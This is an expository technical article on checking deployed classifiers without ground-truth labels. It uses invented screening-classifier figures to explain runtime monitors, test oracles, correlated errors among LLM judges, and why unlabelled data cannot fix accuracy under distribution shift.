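# Checking a deployed classifier when the correct answers are not available

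## What runtime verification needs and what a trained classifier lacks

Runtime verification checks whether a running system satisfies a stated property by observing what the system does. A supervised classifier is a program that has learned to sort inputs into classes from examples whose correct class was already known. Such classifiers filter mail, read medical scans and detect pedestrians in camera images. The property an engineer most wants to check is that the classifier's output is correct, but this requires the correct answer, which is usually unavailable once the classifier is in use.

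Runtime verification got its name from a workshop founded in 2001. Its methods come from model checking, in which a tool examines every possible execution of a model of the system. Runtime verification instead examines a single execution of the system itself. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019), in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, explain that the check covers only what happened but gives very precise information about it. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, add that the method needs no model of the system and so works on a black box. It therefore seems promising for neural networks, whose parameters nobody can read as a design.

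### A property, a monitor and a recorded run

In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues describe three steps for setting up runtime verification: stating the property, building a monitor from it, and connecting the monitor to the system by instrumentation. For a web service, the property might be that it answers every request within two seconds.

The requirement first needs a form that leaves no room for interpretation. An event is any observation about the system, and a trace is a finite sequence of events. Two kinds of event are enough here, the arrival of request number *i* and the sending of the answer to request *i*. Their order alone will not do, because order shows that the answer came after the request and not how long after. So each event carries a time, and the property goes into a logic that can express time limits, such as metric temporal logic:

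$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{request}_i \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\ \text{answer}_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

**G** means "at every point of the trace" and **F** with the interval [0,2] means "at some point between zero and two seconds from now". To write the formula, one has to decide things the English sentence left open, such as whether an error message counts as an answer.

A monitor, in Leucker and Schallhart's definition, is "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". For this property, it can be very simple. It lists open requests with their arrival times, removes each one when it is answered, and reports a violation as soon as any request has been open for more than two seconds. If request 18 arrives at 12.1 seconds and is still on the list at 14.2, the verdict is "false", and nothing the service does later can change it. The monitor can never return "true"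 while the service keeps running, because the next answer may be late. Leucker and Schallhart therefore want a third value, "inconclusive", for a trace that could still go either way. If the monitor has reported nothing, no violation has occurred so far.

Instrumentation records the events and passes them to the monitor. The service's existing log may suffice; otherwise engineers insert recording code or intercept library calls. In every case, the monitor can check only what was recorded.

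Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a paper on monitoring software agents driven by language models, turns that remark into an exact condition. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor sees of a run τ, and b(τ) the right verdict on that run. An exact monitor exists if and only if

$$\text{obs}(\tau) = \text{obs}(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau) = b(\tau')$$

for all runs τ and τ′ that can occur. The proof takes two lines. If two runs look alike but deserve different verdicts, the monitor gives the same verdict on both and errs on one of them. If that never happens, a table from observations to verdicts does the job. The two-second property meets the condition when the log has times in it. Strip the times out, and "request, answer" describes a one-second reply and a five-second reply equally well.

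When the times are recorded, the verdict depends only on the formula and the trace. No expert, second system or judgment about what the answers should have contained is needed, so a service that returns wrong answers within a second still passes.

### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns one of a fixed set of classes. To build one by supervised learning, developers collect pairs (*x*, *y*), where the label *y* is the correct class of *x*. The correct label is also called ground truth, whoever or whatever supplies it. The pairs used for learning are the training data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual account of how a neural network learns. A learning algorithm starts from initial weights and changes them step by step, each time in a direction that reduces the average deviation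 between the network's outputs and the true labels.

Few errors on the training data prove little, because a network can fit the peculiarities of the examples it learned from. Developers therefore hold back a separate test set and count how often the finished classifier is right on it:

$$\text{test accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when output and label agree and 0 when they differ. Every term of the sum contains a label.

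An invented example will supply the arithmetic from here on. A screening classifier reads the record of one examination and either flags the patient as ill or clears the patient as healthy. In testing it flags 80% of the ill patients and clears 90% of the healthy ones. Half the patients in the test set were ill, so test accuracy is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.85, or 85%. For every 1,000 test patients the counts are:

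| Invented screening classifier | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Healthy | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The 80% and the 90% each describe how the classifier performs on one group of patients. The 85% also depends on the half-and-half mix of the two groups, which the developers chose when they built the test set.

### Labelled data in place of a specification

Engineers could write down the two-second limit before the service existed. A classifier has no corresponding specification, and engineers in safety-critical industries ran into this gap early. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) examined the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which assumes that a component's behaviour is fully specified and that engineers can verify each refinement against its specification. A learned component violates that assumption. Engineers can easily state the top-level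 requirement, "identify pedestrians", and they can state and check requirements on the data. But nobody can supply the specification in between, which would define what makes an image an image of a pedestrian.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a working group from the aviation, rail and car industries, tries to define "pedestrian" using a dictionary. The definition "a person going on foot" leaves out people in wheelchairs. Using just "person" includes them, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which needs a definition too. The white paper acknowledges that any non-mathematical definition has this weakness. It matters most when the specification refers to humans or opinions but the system receives pixels or strings of text, and these are the tasks machine learning does well.

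So examples take the place of the definition. For vision components, Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, report that engineers commonly treat the labelled data as the specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) is more cautious, stating that a learned model has no design specification and that its training data are a large but indirect part of one. This second account is closer to the truth. In runtime verification, a specification denotes a set of acceptable traces, so it determines whether any trace is acceptable, including traces nobody thought of. A labelled data set gives the correct answers only for the inputs it contains. Countless functions agree on all of those inputs but disagree on others, including the next patient's.

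A classifier can also learn something nobody intended from its training examples, even when every label is correct. Delseny and colleagues mention one that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

The three steps applied to the web service can also be tried on the classifier. The property is that the output is the correct label, *f*(*x*) = *y*. Instrumentation can record the input, the output, the time taken, and every intermediate value in the network, but it cannot record *y*, because *y* does not occur anywhere in the run. Suppose that two patients of the invented screening classifier have identical records, and that the classifier clears both although one is ill. The monitor receives the same data for both patients, but the correct verdicts are opposite, so by Ferrando's condition no exact monitor exists. More detailed logging does not help, because the network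 computes its intermediate values from *x*, and they hold no information about the patient that *x* does not.

If identical records always belonged to patients with the same diagnosis, the condition would hold and an exact monitor would exist in principle. But building it would require knowing the correct label for every record, and a monitor built with that knowledge could replace the classifier.

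Runtime verification can work for some machine learning systems. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) presents a monitor that checks whether a system that learns by trial and error has gathered enough experience. The monitor reads states, actions and rewards, and gives proper verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied". It can do so because the environment returns a reward after each action, and the reward is part of the trace. A classifier receives no such feedback after it clears a patient.

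Ordinary monitoring can still check some properties of a classifier, such as whether it returns a permitted class on time. Conventional engineering also uses indirect checks on correctness, such as applying an inverse function to the output to see whether it recovers the input, or testing a relation that must always hold. Delseny and colleagues find these checks hard to apply to learned functions, because engineers cannot compute the inverse and have trouble stating relations that the function must always satisfy. Judging whether a single output is correct requires an outside source of correct answers, which software testers call an oracle. Without one, monitors for learned components mostly rely on what Cheng and colleagues call indirect correctness information, such as whether the incoming data still resemble the training data.

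### Why the labels stop when the classifier starts work

Developers need only a limited number of labels, once, and they can choose cases that already have them. *Symbolic Computation in Software Science* (2021) gives the example of machine translation, where books and their published human translations serve as labelled data, although no one produced them for that purpose. The developers of the invented screening classifier could use archived records of patients whose diagnoses were settled long ago.

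Labels become scarce once the classifier is in operation, partly because they are expensive. Each label for the screening classifier requires a specialist's time or a further, perhaps unpleasant, examination, so the expense grows with every patient. Labels can also arrive too late, since the illness may take months to become apparent, while the decision to flag or clear the patient is made today. The delay is shorter for some tasks, such as forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, where the label is available tomorrow.

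The remaining reason labels are missing is that the clinic installed the classifier so that doctors would not have to read every record. This reason would apply even if labels were cheap and quick to get. If a doctor still read every record, the clinic would have a label for each patient but little use for the classifier. Some labels do arrive, but late and only for a selection of patients.

### Two distributions and the ways they can differ

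When single predictions can't be judged right or wrong, the next best option is a statement about many predictions together. The training distribution, *p*ₛ(*x*, *y*), is the joint probability distribution of inputs *x* and labels *y* from which the training and test data came. The deployment distribution, *p*ₜ(*x*, *y*), is the one the classifier meets in operation. The subscripts stand for "source" and "target". Only the inputs from *p*ₜ are visible.

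Test accuracy estimates the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y* for a pair drawn from *p*ₛ. With 1,000 test patients, the hypothetical screening classifier's 85% accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. This reflects only sampling error under *p*ₛ and gives no information about accuracy under *p*ₜ.

Here, the input determines only how probable each label is. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) contrasts this with the simpler assumption that a fixed function assigns each input one correct label. That assumption cannot account for labelling mistakes or hidden causes, such as a risk factor missing from the patient's record. Describing the two cleared patients with identical records requires the probabilistic version.

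A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reads the standard kinds of change off the factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

**Covariate shift** is a change in *p*(*x*) while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the probability of each label for a given input does not change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

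**Label shift** is a change in *p*(*y*) while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Some classes become more or less common, but the members of each class look the same as before. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives an example from infectious disease, where prevention makes infection rarer but those who do fall ill show the same clinical picture. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends assuming label shift for diagnosis in general, because diseases cause symptoms.

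Both kinds of change normally alter the mix of inputs, so they are easy to confuse. They differ in their effect on *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of disease given a symptom. Covariate shift leaves this probability the same, but a change in how common the disease is will usually change it, because Bayes' rule says that *p*(*y* | *x*) equals *p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*) / *p*(*x*). For example, a cough is less likely to mean infection when few people are infected.

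**Concept shift** is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), so the same input now has a different chance of carrying a given label. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), it can be expected where classes are defined relative to a frame of reference, such as "expensive". A flat may have counted as expensive ten years ago and count as cheap today, even if the advertisement, including the rent, is identical. Many definitions also require *p*(*x*) to stay fixed, but the definition without that condition suits deployed systems better, because rents and the standard for judging them tend to change together. For the invented screening classifier, a new guideline could cause concept shift by lowering the threshold at which doctors diagnose the illness. The classifier would give the same outputs for the same records as last year, but more of the patients it clears would count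 as ill.

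## The missing oracle

Software testers had to work without correct answers decades before neural networks were used in cars or clinics. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues' survey of work from 1978 to 2012, credits the term "test oracle" to William Howden, who used it in 1978. It defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a record of what a program received and what it did, though the function may give no verdict on some records.

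An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Either standard is easy to meet alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) covers programs that have no oracle, or whose correct output is too hard to work out in practice. People write many of these programs to find answers they do not have. As a substitute for an oracle, Weyuker describes the pseudo-oracle, a separately written program that takes the same input so that a tester can compare the two outputs.

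A deployed classifier is non-testable for much the same reason. The clinic runs it on records that no doctor has read. Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where they come from, and most of their sources are no help here. There is no formal specification. Some faults, such as a crash, are obvious in any program, but a classifier that clears an ill patient still finishes normally. The remaining options are oracles derived from something else, such as a second program or a known relation between outputs, and after those, a person who checks the output by hand.

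Checking a classifier in operation is also harder than testing in one respect, because the inputs can't be chosen for their known answers. Someone testing a sine routine can choose an angle of 90 degrees, where the answer is known. A clinic can't choose its patients that way, and it needs to know whether each patient's result is correct while there is still time to act on it.

### The perfect monitor

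Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define what an ideal monitor for a classifier would do. Let the oracle function Ω give the correct label Ω(*x*) of every input *x*. The model scope of a classifier *f* is the set of inputs that *f* gets right:

$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

The perfect monitor raises an alarm (1) exactly when *f* is wrong and otherwise stays silent (0):

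$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_f \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both definitions are specific to one model. If the developers retrain the network, its scope will probably change, and so will the perfect monitor, even though the task is the same.

Ω assumes that every input has exactly one correct label, which was not true of the two patients with identical records. This assumption makes monitoring easier, so any difficulty that arises under it will also arise in a real clinic.

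With two classes the difficulty is severe. Write the classes as 0 and 1, and let ⊕ be 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they agree. The perfect monitor is then *f* ⊕ Ω. Now take any monitor *m*, perfect or not, and build a corrected classifier *g* that reverses *f* whenever *m* raises an alarm, so that *g* = *f* ⊕ *m*. It follows that

$$g(x) \oplus \Omega(x) = m(x) \oplus m_f^*(x)$$

The left side is 1 where the corrected classifier is wrong, and the right side is 1 where the monitor is wrong, so they are wrong on exactly the same inputs. A perfect monitor therefore gives a perfect classifier. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can find every error *f* makes by comparing the two outputs. Detecting errors perfectly is therefore as hard as the task itself, and a team that could do it would no longer need *f*.

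With *k* classes, an alarm rules out the class that *f* returned and leaves *k* − 1 candidates. A perfect monitor for a ten-class model is less useful than a perfect classifier because it leaves nine possible labels after each alarm. But a general method for building perfect monitors would solve the classification task. One could use it to build monitors for *k* trivial classifiers, each of which always returns a different class. For any input, exactly one monitor would raise no alarm, and its classifier's output would be the correct label.

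### Monitors that make mistakes

An engineer may object that nobody asked for a perfect monitor. Suppose an invented two-class classifier, more accurate than the screening classifier, makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, and an invented monitor catches 80 of them at the price of 90 false alarms:

| Invented monitor | Alarm | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Classifier right | 90 | 810 | 900 |

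Reversing the classifier's answer at every alarm corrects 80 wrong answers but makes 90 correct ones wrong. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, consistent with the equation, because the monitor is wrong on 20 + 90 = 110 inputs. Reversal improves accuracy only when more than half the alarms are justified, and here only 80 of 170 (47%) are.

The same monitor can still be useful if a person reviews the 170 cases instead. If that person is always right, only the 20 missed errors remain and accuracy rises to 98%. Even a mediocre reviewer helps, since the classifier is right on only 90 of the 170 cases and anyone who is right on more than that improves on it. A random selection of 170 cases would contain about 17 errors, so the monitor lets a reviewer who is always right find nearly five times as many errors per hour. For such a reviewer, checking the flagged cases is worthwhile as long as one review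 costs less than 47% of the harm done by one error.

So the objection is right, and the equivalence argument shows only that no monitor can replace the oracle unless it solves the task. A monitor can still direct a scarce oracle, here the reviewer, to the places where errors are common. However, the 80 and the 90 are counts of right and wrong answers, so obtaining them required labels, and the monitor may not perform as well on next year's patients.

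### Where a monitor can get an advantage

A monitor needs little information to decide when to refer a case to a person. A network that scores two classes at 55% and 45% must return one of them, but a monitor can use the scores to detect that the decision was close. Guérin and colleagues mention a monitor called DOCTOR that computes its alarm from these class scores. DOCTOR needs no information that the network lacks, because an alarm can be useful even if it is wrong more often than right.

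To correct the classifier, a monitor needs some advantage over it. If *f* already makes the best possible use of its input, a monitor that reads only the same input can be right in at most half of its alarms.

Another sensor may give the check an advantage. A blood test that the screening classifier never receives might distinguish the two patients with identical records, in which case the two runs would no longer look alike under Ferrando's condition. If the test were cheap, the developers would give its result to the classifier. A separate sensor is therefore most useful when it is too expensive to use in every case, or when engineers want a check that does not fail when the camera does.

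The correct answer may also become clear later. A shape at the edge of a camera image may be impossible to classify now but obviously a cyclist two seconds later, and a patient whom the classifier cleared may come back ill. These answers come too late to change the original decision, but they can still show how often the classifier errs.

A monitor may also be able to use more computation than the classifier it checks. The network in a car must answer within a fraction of a second, but a much larger model can go through the day's recordings overnight.

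A monitor can instead make a weaker check, testing whether an output has some property that every correct output has. Guérin and colleagues cite work on monitors for object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. These monitors check constraints on the shape of the boxes, which does not require knowing what is in the image. If every correct output satisfies the constraint, a violation proves an error, but a box of the right shape can still surround the wrong thing.

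### What disagreement proves

The most obvious substitute for an oracle is a second classifier, which is Weyuker's pseudo-oracle with training in place of programming. Let two classifiers for the same two classes have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ on the same inputs. Let *d* be the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, and *s* the share on which both are wrong. Where they differ, exactly one of them is wrong. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Counting errors gives

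$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2s \geq d$$

so the larger of the two error rates is at least *d*/2. If the screening classifier and an invented second one disagree on 240 of 1,000 patients, one of them is wrong on at least 120. The proof does not depend on how anyone trained the classifiers or where the patients came from. It assumes only that each patient has one correct label. With more than two classes, both classifiers can be wrong where they differ, and the bound still holds.

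It does not identify the worse classifier. One of the two could be right about all 1,000 patients and the other wrong about 240.

Agreement between the two classifiers does not show how accurate they are. If *d* is zero, they have the same error rate, but that rate can be anything from 0 to 100%. For example, a copy of the screening classifier agrees with it about every patient, whatever its error rate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from this asymmetry between disagreement, which rules out both experts being perfect, and complete agreement, which rules out nothing. The clinic can observe *d* but not *s*, so it must make an assumption about *s* to estimate accuracy from disagreement.

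### How often models share their errors

It is convenient to assume that classifiers make errors independently, because two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs would then both be wrong on only 1%. Engineers once hoped for independent errors from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote decides the output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programmers at two universities, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

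Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test of 200 cases. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, classifiers trained on the same mislabelled or ambiguous examples can easily learn the same mistake.

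Recent measurements on language models give even more reason not to rely on agreement. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better, so each judge is a two-class classifier. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of 400 comparisons. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

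A correlation of that size changes the meaning of agreement. The following figures are computed for two invented classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs:

| Two invented classifiers | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Outputs differ | 18.0% | 7.9% |
| Wrong, among the answers they agree on | 1.2% | 6.6% |

Without labels, only the middle row can be measured. The correlated pair looks more reliable because it disagrees less than half as often as the other pair, but its members are no more accurate, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

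Adding more judges helps slowly. Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation ρ of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies did not lower the correlation, which was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small one lowered it to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

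The pattern also appears outside judging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and architectures. The study also used a strong model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key. This inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of better ones.

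*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but weak voters can make a vote less accurate than its best member even when errors are independent. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the correct answers cannot tell which one.

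The most important quantity is how often all the models are wrong at once, and even a full table of pairwise correlations between their errors does not determine it, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Suppose the inputs fall into four equal groups. Three classifiers are all wrong on one group, and on each of the other groups a different one of them is wrong alone. Each is wrong on half the inputs, and the errors of any two are independent. Now suppose instead that all three are right on one group, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but the three classifiers are all wrong together on a quarter of the inputs in the first case and never in the second.

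In Chen's measurements, 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 cases, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The problems were also open-ended, so models that were all wrong could still give different answers, and their disagreement would reveal an error. Two-class classifiers that are all wrong must give the same answer, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

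Redundancy can still remove many errors. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, nobody can tell from the programs' outputs alone how many errors remain.

### Relations between outputs

Running the same classifier twice on related inputs is cheaper than building a second classifier. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 1.234 can still check a sine program by comparing its results for 1.234 and π − 1.234, because sin(π − *x*) must equal sin *x*. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It links the outputs for several inputs without specifying the correct output for any of them.

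For a classifier, the usual relation is that some change *t* to the input must not change the correct label, so Ω(*t*(*x*)) = Ω(*x*). Moving an examination date by a week should not change whether the patient is ill. If the screening classifier's output changes, the classifier is wrong about either the original or the altered record. The disagreement bound also applies, with *f*(*x*) and *f*(*t*(*x*)) as the two classifiers' outputs. If, hypothetically, the output changes for 40 of 1,000 patients, the classifier is wrong on at least 20 of the original records or at least 20 of the altered ones. Guérin and colleagues cite a similar method for detecting maliciously altered images, which transforms the image and tests whether the prediction stays the same.

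This check has the same blind spot, because a classifier can satisfy the relation and still be wrong. A classifier that clears every patient always satisfies it. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would probably give the same answer for a mirrored photograph, because the snow is still there. Somebody also has to be sure that the relation is true. Mirroring a photograph of a husky doesn't change the correct answer, but mirroring a "turn left" sign turns it into a "turn right" sign.

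Rules can also apply directly to outputs, as with the shapes of boxes. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, a correct rule of this kind is complete but not sound, because it accepts every right answer and many wrong ones. No such rule can check a single output of the screening classifier, since "flag" and "clear" are both always permitted, but a rule may be able to check several outputs together. For example, if the illness is incurable and the classifier flags a patient on Monday and clears the same patient on Tuesday, at least one result is wrong.

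### Alarms from answer counts

A monitor that is itself a classifier also needs checking, and adding another classifier to check it repeats the problem. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) tries to reduce this regress using logic alone, developing an idea from *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024). The user states a requirement, for example that every judge must be right on more than half the cases of each class. The alarm then checks every possible composition of the unknown answer key. If no composition allows all the judges to meet the requirement, at least one of them fails it, whatever the correct answers are.

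The worked example has two graders, GPT-4 and a group of humans, who compared 25 pairs of responses and answered "a is better", "b is better" or "tie". One grader gave these answers 5, 10 and 10 times, the other 4, 18 and 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these counts trigger the alarm at a requirement of 50%. But the published data allow an answer key under which both graders pass:

| Answers of the two graders | Comparisons | A possible answer key |
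|---|---|---|
| a, a | 3 | a |
| a, b | 2 | a |
| tie, a | 1 | a |
| b, b | 10 | b |
| tie, b | 6 | b for four, tie for two |
| tie, tie | 3 | tie |

Under this key, one grader is right on 5 of 6 cases of "a", 10 of 14 of "b" and all 5 ties. The other is right on 4 of 6, 14 of 14 and 3 of 5. Both are above 50% on every class. Measured against the votes of human experts, both graders fell short on at least one class, so the alarm was correct, but its conclusion does not follow from the counts.

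The method can detect a failure in this example if the requirement is stricter. A grader cannot be right about "a" more often than it answered "a". If both graders are right on at least a share *r* of each class, then *r* times the true number of "a" cases is at most 4, the smaller of their two counts. The limit is 10 for "b" and 3 for ties. The true numbers add up to 25 and the limits to 17, so 25*r* ≤ 17 and *r* is at most 68%. A user who requires 70% can therefore conclude, without seeing any correct answers, that at least one grader falls short.

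Such an alarm is never false if it is computed correctly and a correct answer key exists. It cannot identify which judge is failing, and it does not sound when all the judges share a mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel also points out that a proposed answer key can be added to the calculation as one more judge. If the alarm sounds only after the key is added, the key or the judges may be wrong, and the counts are not enough to determine which.

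## Why unlabelled inputs do not determine accuracy

A clinic that cannot check single results may still hope to find out what share of them is right. New records arrive every day, so in time the clinic can know the distribution of inputs, *p*ₜ(*x*), as exactly as it likes. It also has labelled data from the training distribution, *p*ₛ(*x*, *y*). The accuracy it wants to know is

$$\text{acc}_t(f) = \sum_x p_t(x)\; p_t(y = f(x) \mid x)$$

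A classifier's accuracy in operation depends on how common each input is and on the probability that the classifier's answer to it is correct. Unlabelled records show only how common each input is, so the probability of a correct answer has to be estimated from the training data, together with an assumption about how deployment differs from training.

### Why an assumption is necessary

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves how much that assumption must establish. A quantity is identifiable if the available information allows only one value for it. By Proposition 1, without further assumptions, accuracy in deployment is identifiable if and only if the source distribution of inputs and labels, *p*ₛ(*x*, *y*), and the deployment distribution of inputs, *p*ₜ(*x*), allow only one possible distribution of labels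 given inputs in deployment, *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*).

If only one *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) is possible, the formula above gives the accuracy. For the other direction, suppose that two versions, *p* and *p*′, both fit everything the clinic knows. The proof constructs a two-class classifier whose accuracy depends on which version is true:

1. Collect the inputs that occur in operation and on which *p* and *p*′ differ.
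2. Where *p* makes class 1 more probable than *p*′ does, let the classifier return 0.
3. Where *p* makes class 1 less probable, let it return 1.
4. On every collected input the classifier is now wrong more often under *p* than under *p*′, and on all other inputs it is wrong equally often. Its total error is therefore higher under *p*.

Two cases can have the same labelled training data and unlabelled inputs but different error rates, so these data cannot determine which error rate is the real one.

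The classifier in the proof depends on the two versions, so the proposition is about methods meant to work for any classifier. A particular classifier may have the same accuracy under both versions. Suppose two inputs are equally common and the classifier returns 1 for both. If class 1 has probability 90% on one input and 50% on the other, accuracy is 70% whichever input has the 90%.

Anyone who could find the accuracy of every classifier could also work out the more likely label for each input. Two classifiers that differ only on input *x* differ in accuracy by *p*ₜ(*x*) × (2*p*ₜ(1 | *x*) − 1), and solving for *p*ₜ(1 | *x*) shows which label is more likely for that input. Garg and colleagues therefore conclude that identifying accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best possible classifier. The same difficulty applied to the perfect monitor for single outputs.

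Garg and colleagues conclude in their Corollary 1 that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Any method calculates one number from the classifier, the labelled training data and the unlabelled inputs, so if two shifts produce the same unlabelled inputs but different accuracies, the estimate is wrong for at least one of them. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this limit also applies to their own estimator, average thresholded confidence.

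The same problem arises when a classifier gives a set of possible classes instead of one answer. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers sets that should contain the correct class with a chosen probability for patients of every class. A set listing all the classes always contains the correct class but is useless. The paper proves that unlabelled inputs are insufficient for obtaining sets that are both reliable and small without a restriction on *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*).

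### One flag rate, many accuracies

The invented screening classifier shows how far apart the possible answers can be. In testing, where half the patients were ill, it flagged 45% of all patients. Suppose that in operation it flags only 17%, and that the flag is the only input the clinic sees.

**Label shift.** The classifier still flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, but the share of ill patients, π, has changed. The flag rate determines π:

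$$0.80\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi) = 0.17 \;\Rightarrow\; 0.70\,\pi = 0.07 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi = 0.10$$

If 10% of patients are ill, and the classifier flags 80% of ill patients and correctly leaves 90% of healthy patients unflagged, its accuracy is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.89, or 89%. It flags 17% of all patients (8% who are ill and 9% who are healthy), so 0.08 / 0.17 = 47% of its flags are right.

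**Covariate shift.** The meaning of a flag is now what stays the same. In testing, 400 of 450 flagged patients were ill (88.9%) and 450 of 550 cleared patients were healthy (81.8%). Applying these shares to the new flag rate gives

$$0.17 \times 0.889 + 0.83 \times 0.818 = 0.151 + 0.679 = 0.830$$

Accuracy is 83%, and 89% of flags are right.

Let *a* be the share of flagged patients who are ill and *b* the share of cleared patients who are healthy. Accuracy is 0.17*a* + 0.83*b*. Under arbitrary concept shift, both shares can be anything from 0 to 1, so accuracy can be anything from 0% to 100%.

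| Per 1,000 patients in operation | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 151 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 19 |
| Ill and cleared | 20 | 151 |
| Healthy and cleared | 810 | 679 |

The two accuracies differ by only six percentage points, but the errors are very different. Under label shift the clinic sends home 20 ill patients, and more than half of the flags are false alarms, so it should worry about needless examinations. Under covariate shift it sends home 151 ill patients, half of all those who are ill. A doctor would respond quite differently to these two situations, but the flag rate is 17% in both.

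A flag rate below 10% or above 80% would have ruled out label shift, because under label shift any mix of ill and healthy patients gives a rate between those two values. No flag rate can rule out covariate shift.

### A more detailed input

The clinic may not be able to tell which shift has occurred, even though it sees whole records and not just flags. Garg and colleagues show this with a two-Gaussian example. Each input is a single measurement, which follows one bell curve for class 0 and another for class 1. In training, a share α of the inputs comes from class 0. In deployment, the inputs follow the same two curves mixed in a different proportion, β.

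Two explanations fit the distribution of inputs exactly. The more obvious one is label shift, in which class 0 now makes up a share β of cases. The other is covariate shift, in which each measurement keeps its old probability of belonging to class 1. Collecting more unlabelled inputs cannot show which is correct.

Garg and colleagues say that the two readings give different error rates for every classifier. That is too strong, because their derivation contains a sign error: one term should carry β − α where they have α − β. With the sign corrected, the two error rates can coincide. Take curves centred at −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, equal classes in training, and 90% of deployment inputs from the lower curve:

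| Classifier returns 1 above | Accuracy under label shift | Accuracy under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 93% | 78% |

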